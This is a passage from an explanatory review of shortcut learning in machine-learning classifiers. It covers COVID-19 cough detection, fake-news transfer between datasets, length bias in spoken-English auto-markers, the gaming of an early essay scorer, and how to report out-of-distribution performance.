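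|---|---|---|
| Before the end of November 2021 | 0.800 | 0.619 |
| After 29 November 2021 | 0.818 | 0.621 |

Moving to later participants changed the AUC by less than 0.02. Matching lowered it by 0.18 in the earlier group and by 0.20 in the later one. The labels came from PCR tests throughout and the recording procedure was the same, so neither explains the drop. Matching makes the task harder mainly by removing the help that symptoms gave. In the earlier matched set, 93% of people have symptoms, so the classifier must tell COVID-19 from other illnesses. The researchers also found no sign that the classifier did much better in some matched groups than in others.

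The results in the left-hand column show that new data expose a shortcut only if the cue has changed. The earlier test set was designed to include regions, ethnic groups and first languages that were missing from training, and the later one came from a different stage of the pandemic. Both are out-of-distribution tests by the usual standard, but the classifier passed them because all the data had the same recruitment bias.

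The cause of the smaller drop, from 0.846 on the random split to 0.800, remains unclear because the classifier that scored 0.800 was trained on less than half as many people and its test set contained unfamiliar groups.

### Fake news that is only long

Text datasets rarely include that much information about each example. In *When Benchmarks Mislead*, Haroon (2026) fine-tuned the multilingual model XLM-RoBERTa to detect fake news or sarcasm, then tested it on a second dataset for the same task and in the same language, either Urdu or English.

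| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy on its own test set | Accuracy on the other dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ax-to-Grind (Urdu news) | Notri-Fact | 92.9% | 50.1% |
| Notri-Fact (Urdu news) | Ax-to-Grind | 95.3% | 77.3% |
| WELFake (English news) | ISOT | 98.8% | 50.0% |
| ISOT (English news) | WELFake | 100.0% | 50.1% |
| Sarcasm Corpus V2 (forum posts) | TweetEval | 78.7% | 64.0% |

In the first row, the model labelled 13,350 of the 13,388 Notri-Fact articles fake, although half of them were real. Haroon reports a macro F1 of 0.005 for this result. Macro F1 is the average of the F1-scores for the two classes. The counts imply scores of about 0.005 for "real" and 0.67 for "fake", so the average should be about 0.34. Performance did collapse, but the published figure makes it look far worse than guessing.

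Haroon attributes this to article length. In Ax-to-Grind, fake articles average 117 words and real ones 35. Notri-Fact articles average 160 to 170 words whether they are fake or real, so a model that had learned "long means fake" would label nearly all of them fake. The result of the reverse transfer also fits this explanation, because a model trained on Notri-Fact could not learn that cue. That result also rules out opposite labels in the two datasets, since the model would then have scored well below 50%.

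The length control doesn't show which rule the original model used. Haroon cut all Ax-to-Grind articles to 50 words, retrained the model and tested it on articles from the same dataset. F1 fell only from 0.929 to 0.922, so the model can do almost as well there without the full difference in length. The cut did not remove the length cue either, since many real articles are shorter than 50 words. A more direct test would be to shorten the Notri-Fact articles to about 35 words and check whether the original model then classified them as real. If it didn't, the cause would have to be something else that differs between the datasets, such as subject or format.

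Length is a poor explanation for the results on the other datasets. WELFake's fake articles are longer on average, at 893 words against 679, but the model receives only the first 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), or roughly 175 words, so most of that difference is cut off. In ISOT, all the real articles come from the news agency Reuters, and a simple classifier based on word frequencies also gets a perfect score. The model may therefore have learned to recognise the publisher, although Haroon didn't test this. WELFake includes some Reuters articles, so one could check whether the ISOT model does better on those.

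The table leaves out transfer from TweetEval to Sarcasm Corpus V2 because the paper describes it in one place as a repeated collapse and in another as a run that a technical error prevented. Haroon attributes the supposed collapse to length as well. But ironic and ordinary tweets in TweetEval both average about 14 words, so a model couldn't have learned from them that length indicates irony.

The experiments used a single model with one random seed. They show that a model can score near-perfectly on one news dataset and fail on another. Only the Urdu case has a good candidate for the shortcut responsible.

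### Marking spoken English

Sometimes the suspected cue is also part of what the task measures. Better speakers of a foreign language usually say more, so an accurate automatic marker should give longer answers higher marks on average. But a candidate can talk longer without speaking better.

In *Controlling Implicit Shortcut Reliance in L2 Spoken English Auto-markers*, Gao, Gales and Knill (2026) say that an automatic marker takes a shortcut if its scores follow the cue much more closely than human examiners' scores do. They measure how closely scores follow the cue with rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists put the candidates in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The recordings come from learners on an online practice site. ModernBERT and Qwen2.5-72B mark an automatic transcript, and wav2vec 2.0 marks the audio. The researchers didn't fine-tune Qwen, a general language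 model, for marking.

| Scores from | Correlation with examiners | With number of words | With speaking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human examiners | 1.000 | 0.659 | 0.450 |
| ModernBERT | 0.758 | 0.872 | – |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.755 | 0.733 | – |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 0.612 | 0.780 | 0.705 |

Both fine-tuned markers follow length far more closely than the examiners do. This is a reasonable warning sign, but a marker without any bias towards length would show much the same pattern. An examiner's score has an unpredictable part that no marker can reproduce from the answer. The best possible predictor leaves that part out, so its scores vary less and correlate more strongly with everything it can see. For ordinary correlations, the exact relation for such a predictor is

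correlation(marker, words) = correlation(examiner, words) / correlation(marker, examiner).

Dividing 0.659 by ModernBERT's agreement of 0.758 gives 0.87, almost exactly the observed 0.872, though rank correlations may differ slightly. Because of this match, the gap between 0.659 and 0.872 can't be taken as a measure of excessive reliance on length, although the match doesn't prove that ModernBERT is the best possible marker.

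Qwen agrees with the examiners as well as ModernBERT does, but its scores follow the word count much less closely, so a marker can be just as accurate without relying so heavily on length. The audio marker's scores have a correlation of 0.612 with the examiners' scores, lower than the 0.659 for a plain count of words in the transcript.

To reduce the reliance, Gao and colleagues train the markers to minimise

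loss = −correlation(marker, examiner) + λ × correlation(marker, cue),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. At λ of about 0.13, ModernBERT's correlation with word count falls to the human level, and its agreement with the examiners stays competitive. The audio marker needs about 0.17 and loses somewhat more accuracy. Stronger penalties reduce both correlations sharply. An examination board might accept that cost even if the original marker was statistically sound, because candidates who know that length pays will change how they talk.

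None of these correlations shows that a candidate would get a higher mark by talking longer. Researchers could test this by repeating parts of a recorded answer and checking whether the mark goes up.

### Evidence from systems in use

In a 2002 study cited by Gao and colleagues, Powers, Burstein and colleagues tried to trick e-rater, the essay-scoring system of the testing organisation ETS. The most effective entry repeated the same paragraphs 37 times and got the highest possible score from e-rater but the lowest from a human reader. Later ETS research found that essay length alone would have given almost the same scores as this early version of e-rater.

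The repeated essay is strong evidence that the system could be exploited, since it wouldn't earn top marks under any reasonable standard. But because somebody wrote it to exploit the system, it doesn't show how many real candidates padded their essays, or how many concise essays received too low a mark.

There is even less evidence from practice for COVID-19. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Detecting COVID-19* found eight apps in the literature up to August 2021, but an app's existence is not evidence that it was accurate for the people who used it. Measuring that accuracy is difficult because users who get a negative result may never take a PCR test. To trace the errors to a shortcut, researchers would also need to know each user's symptoms. One deliberate exploit and a count of apps are not enough to estimate how much harm shortcuts do in daily use, and nearly all the detailed evidence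 comes from research datasets.

### When a good score does carry over

There is also evidence that ordinary test scores predict accuracy on new data better than these failures suggest. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks, mostly for image classification. They compared each model's accuracy on its usual test set with its accuracy on data from other sources.

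Each model's accuracies on two datasets were rescaled with the probit function, which stretches the ends of the scale so that a rise from 98% to 99% counts for more than a rise from 50% to 51%. On many pairs of datasets, the models then lay close to a straight line. R², which measures the fit, is 1 when every model lies exactly on the line.

| Usual test data | New data | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small photographs | CIFAR-10.2, a new collection made in a similar way | 0.997 |
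| ImageNet, larger photographs | ImageNet-V2, also a remake | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018, worst region | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras, pretrained models | Cameras in new places | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | Cameras in new places | 0.536 |

Scores can fall on new data even when the results lie on a straight line. Suppose the move to new data lowers every model's probit value by 0.5. Accuracies of 80%, 90% and 95% then become about 63%, 78% and 87%. All three models do worse but keep their order, so their scores on the old test are misleading as forecasts but still useful for choosing between them.

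The linear relationship between accuracy on the usual test and accuracy on new data did not hold on a medical task. Models learned to detect breast cancer in tissue images from some hospitals and were tested on images from another, where staining and equipment differed. Among models with 95% accuracy on the usual test, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. Averaging ten training runs per model didn't remove the variation.

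A shortcut could produce this range if some models used a cue that doesn't work at the new hospital and others didn't. Miller and colleagues don't show that this happened, and they suggest that the similarity between images from the same slide or hospital may also contribute.

Differences in how much models rely on a cue help explain when the line should hold. If better models improve together on aligned and conflicting examples, changing the mix of these examples lowers their scores but preserves their ranking. If models with the same score rely on the cue to different degrees, the same change gives them different scores. For example, 100 fine-tuned BERT models had nearly equal MNLI scores but very different results on HANS.

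In-distribution accuracy can still predict accuracy on new data when the training data contains a spurious cue. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) tests this with handwritten digits whose colour usually indicates the label. When the training labels were correct, the relation held even on new data where the colour was less reliable. It broke down when some training labels were wrong and the models trained until they fitted even those. Stopping earlier preserved it. Real datasets nearly always contain some wrong labels, so long fine-tuning on a small dataset may carry this risk, though the result comes from images.

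*ODP-Bench* (2025) covers methods that estimate a model's performance on new data without labels for that data. These methods fail on datasets whose subgroups have a strong spurious correlation between an attribute and the label, which is where a shortcut is most likely. On subgroups without such a correlation, created by splitting an image dataset by category, the average rank correlation for five of the methods was between 0.64 and 0.79.

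Miller and colleagues cite a similar linear pattern for language, on a remake of the reading-comprehension benchmark SQuAD. Remakes follow the original procedure closely and probably reproduce many of the original's cues, so they are good for detecting models tuned too closely to one test set but are weak tests for shortcuts.

### What to report before trusting a score elsewhere

Developers who want others to trust a score should first take their training and test data from separate sources. If the system will be used with new speakers, no speaker should appear in both sets, and the same goes for microphones, clinics or publishers. Ferrer and colleagues list some easy mistakes, such as cutting a long recording into pieces and dividing them randomly between the sets, or making altered copies of recordings before the split, so that near-duplicates end up in both. They also recommend using unfamiliar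 speakers when choosing between versions of a model, because testing on familiar speakers favours the version that has adapted most to those voices.

Testing on new speakers does not reveal a shortcut if their recordings contain the same cue. A model trained on the original Pitt recordings would probably still score high on new patients with Alzheimer's disease, because the background noise would still differ between patients and controls. A report also needs the accuracy on examples where the cue conflicts with the correct label, or on a matched set when several cues occur together, along with the number of examples. With only 200 examples and an accuracy around 50%, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points in either direction. After worst-group training, the report should also cover cues that the training did not target.

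The report should give the score of a baseline that sees only the suspected cue. For the COVID-19 recordings, that baseline was a single question about symptoms, and for spoken English it was a word count. Haroon recommends publishing the average length of the texts in each class, which is an easy first step, but a classifier that sees only length would show how well length alone predicts the class. Ferrer and colleagues also ask for the majority baseline.

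If the system will make yes-or-no decisions, developers should also fix the threshold before the final test. The AUC summarises performance across all thresholds, and the equal error rate used for spoofing detectors is calculated at a threshold chosen using the test answers. Neither measures how many mistakes users would experience.

These checks depend on information about participants that researchers have to collect before they know which cue will matter. Coppock and colleagues ask researchers to publish how they recruited participants, along with details such as age, gender, location and symptoms. They could build their matched test set only because they had this information for everyone.
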